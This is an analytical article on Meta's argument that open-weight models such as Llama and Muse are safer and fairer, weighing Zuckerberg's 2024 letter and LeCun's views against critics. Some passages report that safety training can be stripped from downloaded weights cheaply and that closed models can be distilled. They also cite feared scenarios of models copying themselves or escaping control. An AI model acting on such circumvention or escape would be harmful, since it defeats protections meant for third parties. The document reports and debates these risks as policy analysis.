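# Meta's public argument that open-source AI is safer and fairer

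## Meta's models and what it means to release them

Meta Platforms is the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since February 2023 it has released a series of large language models, the kind of AI program that chatbots run on, and has published many of them as files that anyone with the right hardware can download. Its main American competitors, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on their own servers and charge for access. Meta has defended its practice in letters, essays and blog posts, arguing that open models spread power, improve security and keep the United States ahead of China. But in April 2026 it launched a flagship model that nobody outside the company could download, and since August 2026 it has published some of its new models and withheld others.

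Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun made most of the argument. Zuckerberg founded the company and still runs it. His shares carry most of the votes, and he calls Meta "a founder-controlled company" in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. LeCun, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), joined in 2013. He spent five years as founding director of FAIR, the company's research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. In November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company with Meta as a partner, Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). Until then he argued for open models as a senior employee of a company that was releasing them.

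Meta makes its money from advertising and does not depend on selling access to models. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology policy adviser, argues in NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* that giving weights away therefore costs Meta little and undercuts rivals that charge. The trade publication PPC Land noted that Zuckerberg's roughly 6,500 words about the future of AI in August 2026 did not mention advertising.

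### What weights are

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text, adds it to the text, and predicts again. It computes each prediction through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and they start out random. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction for a passage with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Meta trained the largest of its first Llama models, which has 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

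A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. When training stops, they stop changing, and the file that stores them contains everything the model has learned. The software that runs the model is short by comparison and usually public, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

The file can be very large, though. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. It uses only 42 billion of them for any one token, which keeps it reasonably fast, but the computer's memory has to hold them all. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta recommends two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That total of a terabyte leaves about ten bits for each weight, compared with the sixteen that were long standard among developers. Muse Glimmer, a smaller model released in August 2026,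 has 30 billion weights. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) offers copies with the weights rounded more coarsely. At four or five bits per weight, the model takes up less than 20 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop.

### What a downloader can do

A closed model is available to outsiders only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Users send in text and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, which lets them do several things that customers of a hosted service cannot.

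The simplest use of a released model is to run it privately. The text never leaves the owner's machine, and IT-Online reported that Meta advertises Muse Glimmer as working with or without an internet connection. Bhattacharjee gives the example of a hospital that wants a capable model but needs to keep sensitive data in the building. With a local copy, users don't have to rely on a hosted service's promise not to look at what they send.

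Anyone who downloads the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. The procedure is the same as in the original training, but it uses far fewer examples and costs a small fraction as much. A few thousand well-chosen documents can teach a model the vocabulary of a trade or make it better at a language the developer neglected. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they set the terms and can refuse a job.

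When people run a model on their own computers, nobody else can block their requests. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but this training is stored in the weights, so more training can undo it. Developers of hosted models also filter what goes in and what comes out, and a person running a downloaded copy can leave those filters off. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public. This makes the downloaded copy more likely to refuse, but it does not stop people from training it again.

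Finally, a downloader can keep the model. The developer of a hosted model can patch it, raise its price, change its rules or withdraw it, and customers have to accept the change. Anyone who had built a product on Llama, Meta's first model family, could keep using the model after April 2026, when Meta's new flagship was closed. But a saved copy doesn't improve, so if the developer stops publishing models, users are left with one that slowly falls behind. The developer also can't recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

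Distillation is another way to obtain a model's abilities, and it does not strictly need the weights. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another and usually stronger one, the teacher. Somebody sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to give similar answers. With hosted access the student typically learns from the teacher's finished text, but somebody who has the weights can train it on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These give much more information per example than the single token the teacher picked. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, training then reduces the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

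Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling its larger Muse models, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post by Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models. Distillation lets a developer publish a smaller model derived from one it keeps private. Outsiders can also distil a closed model, even if its terms of service forbid it, so no closed model is completely closed. According to NDTV, officials in Washington fear that Chinese laboratories are using distillation to turn expensive American closed models into cheap open ones.

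### The steps between closed and open

"Open" and "closed" are the two ends of a range, and Meta has released models at most points along it.

Muse Spark, the first model in the Muse family that followed Llama, was mostly closed at first. In April 2026 it ran the assistant in Meta's apps, and only selected partners could try a "private preview" through an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model). Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which customers could pay to use.

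A further step is hosted access for any paying customer. Meta began offering this in July 2026, when its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented the Meta Model API and an improved model. Meta also sells access to its strongest models. According to its *Muse Wonder* (2026), it offered Muse Wonder through the API and its coding product, Muse Code, but the larger Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. Access to Muse Ember, a small model from November 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, as Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reported. A great many people can afford a model at prices like these, but they can use it only on Meta's terms.

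Meta's conditions for downloading model weights vary. For the first Llama, it approved researchers' access case by case and prohibited commercial use. It also let businesses use later Llama models, under its own licences, which kept some restrictions. Muse Spark Open also has a Meta-written licence, with what the company calls "limited commercial terms".

A permissive licence removes most such conditions. Muse Glimmer has a permissive licence called Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work and requires little more than keeping the legal notices. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called this a step up from the "janky" licences of Llama.

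In the most open kind of release, a developer publishes the training data and training code along with the weights. Outsiders can then check what the model learned from and, with enough computers, build it again. No Llama or Muse model has come with all of this. People can download and alter Muse Glimmer, but an analysis in the Jewish World Review pointed out that they do not get all the ingredients that went into it. "Open-weight" therefore describes Meta's releases better than "open source", the phrase Meta prefers. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of "open source", uses the phrase in a stricter sense, to mean that anyone may use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose.

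The Muse name no longer shows whether a model is open or closed. Meta released the closed Muse Wonder and the open Muse Spark Open three days apart. The open model is also not identical to the hosted one. In August, Meta promised to release the weights for what Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) called "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2. By the time it did, its hosted line had reached Spark 1.3, with Wonder above that.

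### From Llama to Muse

Meta lost control of its first Llama model within days. It began taking applications from researchers in late February 2023, and on 3 March somebody posted the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users pass files directly between their computers. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* puts the gap between the two events at barely a week. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology firm had previously lost a proprietary AI model to the public. Meta sent out copyright takedown notices, which can remove links from websites but not copies from people's disks, and by then several online communities were sharing the file. The first Llama spread widely because Meta's restricted release failed, not because Meta had a policy of releasing it openly.

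The main events since then are these:

- **24 February 2023:** Meta announces LLaMA, as it then spelled the name, in four sizes for approved researchers.
- **3 March 2023:** The LLaMA weights appear on 4chan.
- **July 2023:** Meta releases Llama 2 and allows commercial use.
- **23 July 2024:** Meta releases Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg publishes his letter "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".
- **April 2025:** Meta releases Llama 4.
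- **30 July 2025:** Zuckerberg writes, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source".
- **8 April 2026:** Meta launches Muse Spark, which Simon Willison (2026), in *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark*, describes as "hosted, not open weights".
- **10 August 2026:** Zuckerberg publishes *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta releases the weights of Muse Glimmer.
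- **15 October 2026:** Meta releases the weights of Muse Spark Open.

### Three claims

Meta's argument changed in emphasis over these years, but three claims run through it, and each of them is open to evidence.

The first argument concerns power. In July 2024 Meta wrote that open access "guards against concentrating power in the hands of a small few", in a summary that Geek News Central reprinted. Two years later Zuckerberg made the same argument about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. He said the danger lies in a few people or institutions holding it, so as many people as possible should have it. This supports publishing weights in particular only if a download gives people some power that a cheap hosted account does not. Few households own two Mac Studios with a terabyte of memory between them, so most users of Muse Spark Open will probably rent it from a company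 that hosts it, such as Together AI or Fireworks. They would then depend on that company instead of Meta.

Zuckerberg claims that "widely deployed open source systems have proven more secure" because more people look for flaws and fix them, and that AI will go the same way once defenders everywhere have strong models. That record comes from software whose code programmers can read. Nobody can read 816 billion numbers that way, so it is unclear how much of the record applies to AI. The security argument also depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools, closed models and the internet already make possible. A published model adds little if it helps attackers do what they could do anyway, but it could add a lot if it gives them new abilities, since it cannot be recalled.

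The third claim is that the United States needs strong open models to stay ahead of China. In August 2026 Meta said it wanted American open models "to be the best globally". Chinese developers had by then dominated the open-weight market for a couple of years, with Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM as the leading families, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. The reasoning is that if people abroad are going to build on a free model, it should be an American one. But Chinese laboratories can download American models as easily as anyone else, so the claim holds only if the United States gains more from a model's spread than China gains from having the weights.

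## Zuckerberg's 2024 letter

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The largest of its three models had 405 billion weights, and Meta presented it as the first open model at the frontier, meaning about as capable as the best closed models of the day. The same day, Zuckerberg (2024) published *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, which explained why Meta was giving the models away.

Elon Musk, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and many venture capitalists praised the letter. Some of the venture capitalists were campaigning against new rules for AI. A Californian bill, SB 1047, and a federal one, the ENFORCE Act, would have limited which models companies could release openly, and Time called the letter "a deft political move". The critics who replied that week mostly disputed particular steps in Zuckerberg's reasoning, and several did not object to the release of Llama 3.1 itself.

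### The example of Linux

Zuckerberg starts with the history of operating systems, and believes that AI will develop in a similar way. In the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each paid to develop their own closed version of Unix, and it was hard to imagine advanced software coming from anywhere else. Then developers began to adopt Linux, whose code anybody could read and change, at first because it was cheap and they could modify it. Over time it became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, with more software built around it, and it now underlies cloud computing and most mobile devices.

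Zuckerberg's history of Linux is sound, but his claim that AI will develop the same way is a prediction, and he attached dates to it. He wrote that Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models, while Llama 3 competed with the best, and he expected Llama to be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. He also expected most developers to start using mainly open models after Llama 3.1. Meta released only one more generation of Llama before it turned to the closed Muse Spark.

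Linux improved because outsiders sent in changes to the code and the maintainers built the good ones into the next version. Outsiders can fine-tune Llama, write tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it, but the next version comes out of a new training run, which few organisations can afford. Training used 15 trillion tokens of text and up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to figures from Meta's technical paper that Zvi Mowshowitz cited in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, a reply in his newsletter. The comparison therefore fits the reasons developers first adopted Linux better than the reasons Linux later overtook its closed rivals. Mowshowitz credited Zuckerberg with admitting, in an interview about the release, that he had made the Linux prediction before and been wrong, but expected the prediction to be wrong again.

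Other replies concerned the word "open". LWN, a news site for Linux developers, called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best", and one of its readers answered that the licence was "unquestionably proprietary". According to Xataka On's *Mark Zuckerberg Keeps Saying That His AI Model Is Open Source*, Simon Willison thought the letter a "fascinating" and "influential document" but added that "we have lost the battle" to stop Meta misusing the term. The wording matters because Zuckerberg uses the record of Linux as his evidence, and that evidence is weaker the more Llama's terms differ from those of Linux.

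### What developers and Meta would gain

Anyone who downloads a model gets most of the benefits Zuckerberg offers developers: privacy, the ability to fine-tune, and a model that no supplier can withdraw. These benefits don't depend on Llama being the best model in the world.

He also claims that developers could run the 405-billion-weight model on their own machines for roughly half the price of using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alyssa Vance, whom Mowshowitz quotes, "laughed out loud" at this. She wrote that the figure would hold for somebody with millions of dollars' worth of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team and dozens of simultaneous users at every hour of the day. The largest technology companies might meet those conditions, but the licence excluded them. For smaller users, the saving depended on renting the model from a company that could keep its machines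 busy.

Zuckerberg's last argument to developers is that open models are advancing faster than closed ones, so it makes sense to build on what will become the standard. This argument depends on the gap between them continuing to close, and people disagreed about how far it had closed by July 2024. LeCun said that Llama 3.1 performed "on par with the best closed models". In the human comparisons that Meta published, GPT-4o clearly beat Llama 3.1, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Mowshowitz saw little reason to choose Llama 3.1 as a chatbot and expected people to use it mainly for training other models.

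Zuckerberg then explains how releasing Llama openly serves Meta's own interests. He wants to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's. Llama can become an alternative only if other companies build tools and chips for it, which they won't do if only Meta uses it. He adds that Meta's business doesn't rely on selling access to models, and that the company saved billions of dollars after it published its data-centre designs and suppliers standardised on them.

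Zuckerberg isn't worried about losing a technical lead, because he expects competition to stay so close that any one model gives its owner little advantage. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called this a good point for "this particular arms race" but expected the race to slow down eventually. Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg was contradicting himself by claiming that Meta loses little by giving Llama away because others will have models just as good, yet must build Llama at great expense because it can't rely on theirs. The two claims are compatible if Meta's concern is the terms on which it could get a rival's model, since a competitor could withdraw even a good model that Meta's business relied on. But then the case for openness depends on Meta's position in the market, which can change. Sceptics already had a simpler explanation. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*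 (2024) reported their view that Meta had come late to AI and was using a free model to open up a field that others led.

### The safety argument

Zuckerberg's claim about safety is comparative. He writes that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives", and his reasoning has seven steps:

1. AI can cause harm that nobody running it intended, or a bad actor can use it to cause harm on purpose.
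2. Most of what people fear from AI is unintentional harm. This ranges from bad health advice to systems that copy themselves or pursue some goal to the detriment of humanity.
3. Outsiders can examine open systems more closely than closed ones, and such scrutiny has made open source software more secure. Open AI should therefore cause less unintentional harm.
4. Models learn from information that is already on the internet, so the starting point for judging intentional harm is whether a model helps a bad actor more than a search engine would.
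5. At some point, individuals may be able to use AI to create entirely new harms.
6. Governments and large institutions will be able to stop them, because they have more computing power, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation.
7. Releasing models openly gives everyone models of a similar generation.

Zuckerberg divides harm into intended and unintended, which by definition covers all harm. Mowshowitz objected to his treating unintended harm as a mistake. Unintended harm can also result from everyone following their own incentives. For example, a company might skip a safety test to launch before a rival. It intends no harm, but it has weighed the risk and accepted it, so an outsider who points out the missing test isn't telling the company anything new.

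The claim about scrutiny takes a fact about software and assumes it also holds for AI. Mowshowitz argued that scrutiny works for Linux because users' interests line up. Somebody who fixes a security hole in Linux protects their own machine as well as everyone else's, and there is usually time to fix a fault after it has done some damage. A model's refusal to help with a weapon protects other people and only gets in the way of the person asking. Zuckerberg writes that Llama, used with safety systems such as Llama Guard (a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs), will likely be safer than closed models. That can be true for a business that wants a well-behaved product, but the claim doesn't cover a user who leaves Llama Guard out.

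Zuckerberg does mention catastrophic risk, although Mowshowitz also complained that he never does, even to deny it. He refers to "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity" and counts most of them as unintentional harm. His argument depends heavily on this classification, because it places the largest risks in the category that outside scrutiny is supposed to address. He doesn't explain how outsiders would notice in time that a model was about to escape control.

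Tests are needed to tell whether a given model meets the standard for harm that Zuckerberg set with his search engine comparison. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 gave "insignificant uplift", or extra help, to people trying to carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz was over 99% confident that the model was safe, but he said that Meta's tests were not what convinced him. He argued that testers need a copy with its safeguards removed, since that is what an attacker will have. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI, said that his team could strip the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in minutes for 50 cents. Joshua Saxe of Meta replied that the company had published its security tests and a paper on its assessment along with the model.

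Some evidence supported Zuckerberg's side. Ladish said that most attackers he knew of had used GPT-4, a closed model, because they wanted the best one available. He thought Llama 3.1 might be the first open-weight model that some of them would prefer, partly because OpenAI could shut down a customer's malicious fine-tuned model and Meta could not. On LWN, a reader compared powerful open AI to a public toolkit for nuclear or biological weapons. Another replied that the science of such weapons is already widely known and that the hard part is producing the components. That reply supports the search-engine comparison for a model that repeats facts. But a model that could guide somebody through production and correct errors along the way would help with the part the second reader considered hard.

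On the day of the release, the NZ Herald noted that people had already used other open source AI tools to make child sexual abuse imagery. A search engine is a poor baseline for that kind of harm because these tools create new imagery.

Zuckerberg accepts that AI may one day enable new harms. If it does, his case depends on a prediction that large actors will be able to stop small ones. His evidence is Meta's experience with its social networks, where "our more robust AI systems" catch people who use weaker ones. Mowshowitz pointed out that Meta wins these contests because it has better tools than its opponents. If everyone has the same models, the defender's remaining advantage is more computing power. This may well be enough against spam or software attacks, where a defender can run thousands of copies of a model to look for threats. It helps much less when the defence has to happen in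 the physical world.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, made this objection in Time. He said an attacker "needs only to get lucky once", but the defender has to succeed every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment takes years to deploy. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, their chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real defenders learn from failed attacks, so this calculation is too pessimistic for most crime. But for a harm that only has to happen once, Zuckerberg's argument requires defenders to succeed at a very high rate, and he gives no reason to expect that they will.

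Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent." He expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama to hold on to power. He also noted that countries with weak institutions and few resources are more exposed to AI-powered attacks. Under Zuckerberg's plan, those countries would have the same models as everyone else, but possibly less computing power than their attackers.

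The argument is much stronger for 2024 than for later years. The conclusion that releasing Llama 3.1 was acceptable requires only the search-engine standard and some confidence that the model met it. Mowshowitz, a hostile reader, agreed with that conclusion. The claim that open AI will remain safer as models improve also requires believing that outside scrutiny works on AI and that greater computing power favours the defence. Even then, Zuckerberg would have shown only that open AI is safer than closed AI, not how safe either is.

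### The China argument

Zuckerberg then considers states with large resources, and names China. He is answering people who want American companies to close their models so that China can't have them:

1. The advantage of the United States is decentralised, open innovation.
2. China will get the leading models even if they are closed. It is good at espionage, the files are easy to carry away, and most technology companies are far from being able to prevent this.
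3. In a world of only closed models, a few big companies and America's adversaries would therefore have the best ones, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.
4. Confining American developers to closed models would also make it more likely that the United States does not lead at all.

He concludes that the country should build a strong open ecosystem and have its leading companies "work closely with our government and allies", so that they get the most from new advances and keep a lasting first-mover advantage.

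Zuckerberg's claim about theft is partly a description of how companies guarded their models in 2024 and partly a prediction that they can't or won't improve. Few critics defended the companies' security. Mowshowitz called the weakness of the laboratories "an excellent point" and a reason to lock them down. Zuckerberg writes that stealing models "that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes, which a large thumb drive can hold. But Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, wrote that because weights run to hundreds of gigabytes, a company can detect and prevent their theft more easily than the theft of code or an idea.

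Heim also thought that theft differs from publication because a thief keeps a stolen model secret in order to exploit it, whereas a release reaches everyone, including criminals who could never have broken into a laboratory. Miotti said more bluntly that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Arthur Breitman, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that China had failed to steal or copy several key military technologies, such as the design of nuclear submarine propellers. Yet he had no doubt that China could build a model like Llama 3.1 by itself. If so, publishing Llama 3.1 gave away little because China could build its own, rather than because China could steal it, as Zuckerberg argued.

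The claim that small organisations would miss out is true in a limited sense. Startups can pay to use closed models, as many did in 2024, but they don't get the freedoms that come with having the weights. It is an empirical question whether this handicap harms the United States more than China's access does, and Zuckerberg estimates neither harm.

His prediction about American leadership has the weakest support. If China does steal everything, closing models would achieve little, but it wouldn't follow that opening them puts the United States ahead, since both countries would have the same models either way. Mowshowitz observed that nobody maintains Linux to give America the lead in operating systems, and that Linux doesn't give it that lead. It is also unclear what the first-mover advantage consists of. Zuckerberg proposes close cooperation with governments, but not giving them models before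 the public.

If laboratories could protect their weights, keeping a model closed would deny China something but put American startups and universities at some disadvantage. Zuckerberg avoids that trade-off by assuming that protection will fail. Mowshowitz noticed that this assumption has an awkward consequence, because if nobody can keep a powerful model out of the wrong hands, a dangerous one has to be prevented before anyone builds it.

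### No stopping point

Zuckerberg describes "rigorous testing and red-teaming" (in which testers act as attackers) to reduce risks before release, but he doesn't say what level of capability or test result would lead Meta to withhold a model's weights. His reasoning doesn't imply a limit either. If large actors can restrain small ones because everyone has similar models, then the more dangerous a model is, the more important it is that everyone has it.

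Mowshowitz thought the only news in the letter was what he read as a promise to keep releasing open models until somebody stopped Meta. He had understood Zuckerberg's earlier position to be that Meta would open some models, when it was safe and the model wasn't the product, and perhaps not others. He also objected that Zuckerberg had argued against a world with no open models, which hardly anyone wanted. The actual disagreement was over whether there should be a limit on what people can download, given that nobody can take a release back. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had looked forward to Llama 3.1 and praised it, but warned that releasing a frontier model would soon become irresponsible. Chris McKay, in *The Illusion of Open Source AI*, wanted regulators to assess and approve open releases of frontier models once the models became more capable, though he didn't think they were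 capable enough yet.

Mowshowitz allowed for a kinder reading, in which the letter was mostly talk. On that reading, Zuckerberg had little to gain by voicing doubts once he had decided to release this model, and his real policy would become visible only if he later held something back. A year later, he cited risks from superintelligence as a reason for caution, as Beatrice Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

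## Yann LeCun's case for open models

On 19 September 2023, ten months before Zuckerberg's letter, LeCun put Meta's case to the US Senate Intelligence Committee. He said that safety and access were the "two defining issues" in AI, and that sharing current technology openly was a way to start addressing both. But he was more guarded than Zuckerberg would be. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he wrote that not every model can or should be open, and he asked governments to agree on common standards for testing and transparency.

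LeCun gave his reasons more fully in posts and interviews over the next three years. He makes three independent arguments: that a few companies shouldn't control what everybody reads, that shared systems become safer as more people work on them, and that language models are too limited to justify controls on research.

### Who controls the answers

LeCun expects people to replace search engines with AI assistants, until nearly everything they read comes through them. He argues that if a handful of companies on the American west coast make all the assistants, they will shape what everyone else knows. In March 2024 he called this concentration of power a much bigger danger than everything else, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

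LeCun argues that no single assistant can seem fair to everyone, because people disagree about what counts as bias, so a better-behaved company wouldn't solve the problem. A large company will also try to offend as few customers as possible. Google had just shown how this can go wrong, when its Gemini model drew Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. LeCun's remedy is to have many AI systems, just as democracies have many news sources. Many groups can fine-tune a large model, though few can train one. He mentioned a project to teach Llama 2 all 22 of India's official languages, and a former colleague who wanted to bring medical information in local languages to people in Senegal, where doctors are scarce. He told TIME in January 2024 that people around the world would contribute to such systems, as they do to Wikipedia, only if the platform was open.

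These examples show that open weights can widen access, but a fine-tuned Llama is less independent than a rival newspaper because Meta chose the underlying model's training data and decides whether there will be a successor. Fridman raised the concern that left and right would each pick their own model and drift further apart. LeCun answered that free speech has limits too, and that open systems could include a minimum set of guardrails, with each community adding its own. He had in mind a future design that searches for answers that satisfy a list of objectives. He didn't explain what would stop someone who downloaded the model from deleting an objective.

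To reduce dependence on companies like Meta, LeCun proposed that many countries train a model together. Each would keep its data on its own computers and exchange only weights with the others. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leadership in this, "but that didn't quite fly". After leaving Meta, he started the plan as Project Tapestry with colleagues from the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open source AI. Groups from India, Japan, Vietnam and several European countries took part, as did IBM and Nvidia. If the project works, no single company could end it by changing its policy. But LeCun also said that people will use the best system available, and that the models countries had built alone were good but not great. The project had held its first workshop only that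 May.

### Shared work and safety

At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Warner, said that talk of democratising access reminded him of the social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later. LeCun replied that the AI systems released so far were basic infrastructure, like the software of the internet, where open platforms had won. Zuckerberg later made a similar argument using Linux. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, accepted LeCun's argument for things like internet protocols but was "less convinced" about specific powerful models. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Ding preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, which let researchers experiment through an API while the company set rules on use.

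Another senator, Martin Heinrich, asked whether a developer can know in advance if releasing a model is a good idea. LeCun described thousands of hours spent trying to make Llama 2 misbehave, a trial by hackers at the DEF CON conference, and rewards for people who reported weaknesses. He added that other open language models had been available for three years without the feared harm. All of this is evidence that outsiders find faults, but it is weaker evidence about Meta's control over who gets a model. LeCun said that Meta had "kind of vetted" the people who could download the first Llama, but didn't mention that its weights had leaked within days.

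LeCun also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, along with more than 1,800 other people. They accepted that malicious users can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary technology, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They said they disagreed about how to manage and release open source AI, so their signatures support openness as a principle more than any particular release of weights.

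On the podcast, LeCun compared AI to jet engines. Engineers made these extremely reliable through decades of small improvements, without a general theory of engine safety or a separate group working on it, because a better engine is also a safer one. He expects AI to improve in the same way, and calls it ridiculous to think that one slight mistake would kill everybody. Aviation authorities also certify engines before they carry passengers, and LeCun doesn't object to that sort of rule. On 1 November 2023 he wrote that regulating products is fine, and even necessary for something like driving assistance, but that he objected to regulating research and development, particularly through limits on computing power. Open weights don't fit this distinction well, because releasing them shares a research result and also gives anyone a working product they can use the same day.

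LeCun argues that deliberate misuse can be countered by what he calls "my good AI against your bad AI". If someone builds a harmful system, he says, the police will have a smarter one. TIME's interviewer, Billy Perrigo, objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have in a world of open source AI. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. That may have been true in 2024, but it doesn't explain how the police would stay ahead. Elsewhere in the interview he said that openness speeds up progress, so "the bad guys always trail behind". This argument has the same problem as Zuckerberg's version, because a release gives both sides the same model.

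### What language models lack

LeCun argues that language models lack four things that intelligence needs: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He supports this by comparing how much data a model and a child take in. A large model of early 2024 learned from about 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. He concludes that most of what people know comes from watching and handling the world and is missing from text.

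Perrigo objected that text contains the whole history of human knowledge, while a small child's eyes take in mostly basic facts about space. LeCun replied that most knowledge never gets written down. In a late 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun put the child's total data at about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the largest language models learn from, according to The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*. On these figures, the child no longer has more data than the model. The remaining argument is that a child learns about gravity and the permanence of objects within months, while language models struggle with such things. Brown answered that models can already solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data.

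LeCun argued that these limits make current systems less dangerous. He told TIME that they can't invent anything and only repeat public information that anyone could find with Google. He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found the systems didn't make it easier to plan a biological attack. He also told Fridman that instructions wouldn't be enough, since even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for building a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines before one worked.

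LeCun gives separate reasons for calling the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous". He says that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that evolution gave this desire to social species such as humans and baboons but not to orangutans, and that engineers would have no reason to build it in. He also expects progress to be gradual, with cat-level systems long before human-level ones. Perrigo, who was agnostic about extinction, wrote afterwards in his newsletter that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. His point holds even if LeCun is right about extinction, because a model with no common sense could still be very good at the one task an attacker needs.

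### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. In September 2023, the investor Bill Gurley accused AI companies of doing this, saying they were spreading a "negative open-source message" because open models were their biggest threat (Fortune, 2023). On 29 October, Max Tegmark, a physicist who warns about extinction from AI, challenged LeCun on X to answer the arguments with something better than "snark and corporate lobbying". LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". He said Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving them ammunition, and that if their "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI (quoted in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*).

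Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and neither was running an AI company. Hinton made roughly this point to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who had made a similar accusation, when he said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping those who wanted to protect their business, according to posts collected by DailyAI. This is a significant concession, because if some of the people giving the warnings believe them and gain nothing from them, a rival's profit motive doesn't refute the warnings.

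Hinton also mocked the idea that good AI will beat bad AI, proposing to open-source nuclear weapons because the good guys "will always have bigger ones". When Fridman raised nuclear weapons a few months later, LeCun rejected the comparison, arguing that AI advances continuously and breakthroughs spread quickly, so nobody gets a decisive lead. This addresses the fear that one country will develop advanced AI first, but not Hinton's worry that owning a bigger weapon doesn't protect anybody from a smaller one.

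Hassabis denied the charge and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. The evidence about motives is mixed. Altman had asked Congress for regulation in May 2023, but told lawmakers he didn't want to slow down open source. In remarks quoted by Fortune, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that open-sourcing very powerful AI would be a bad idea, but admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". So LeCun was right that his rivals had commercial reasons to keep models closed, though Meta also had commercial reasons to want them open.

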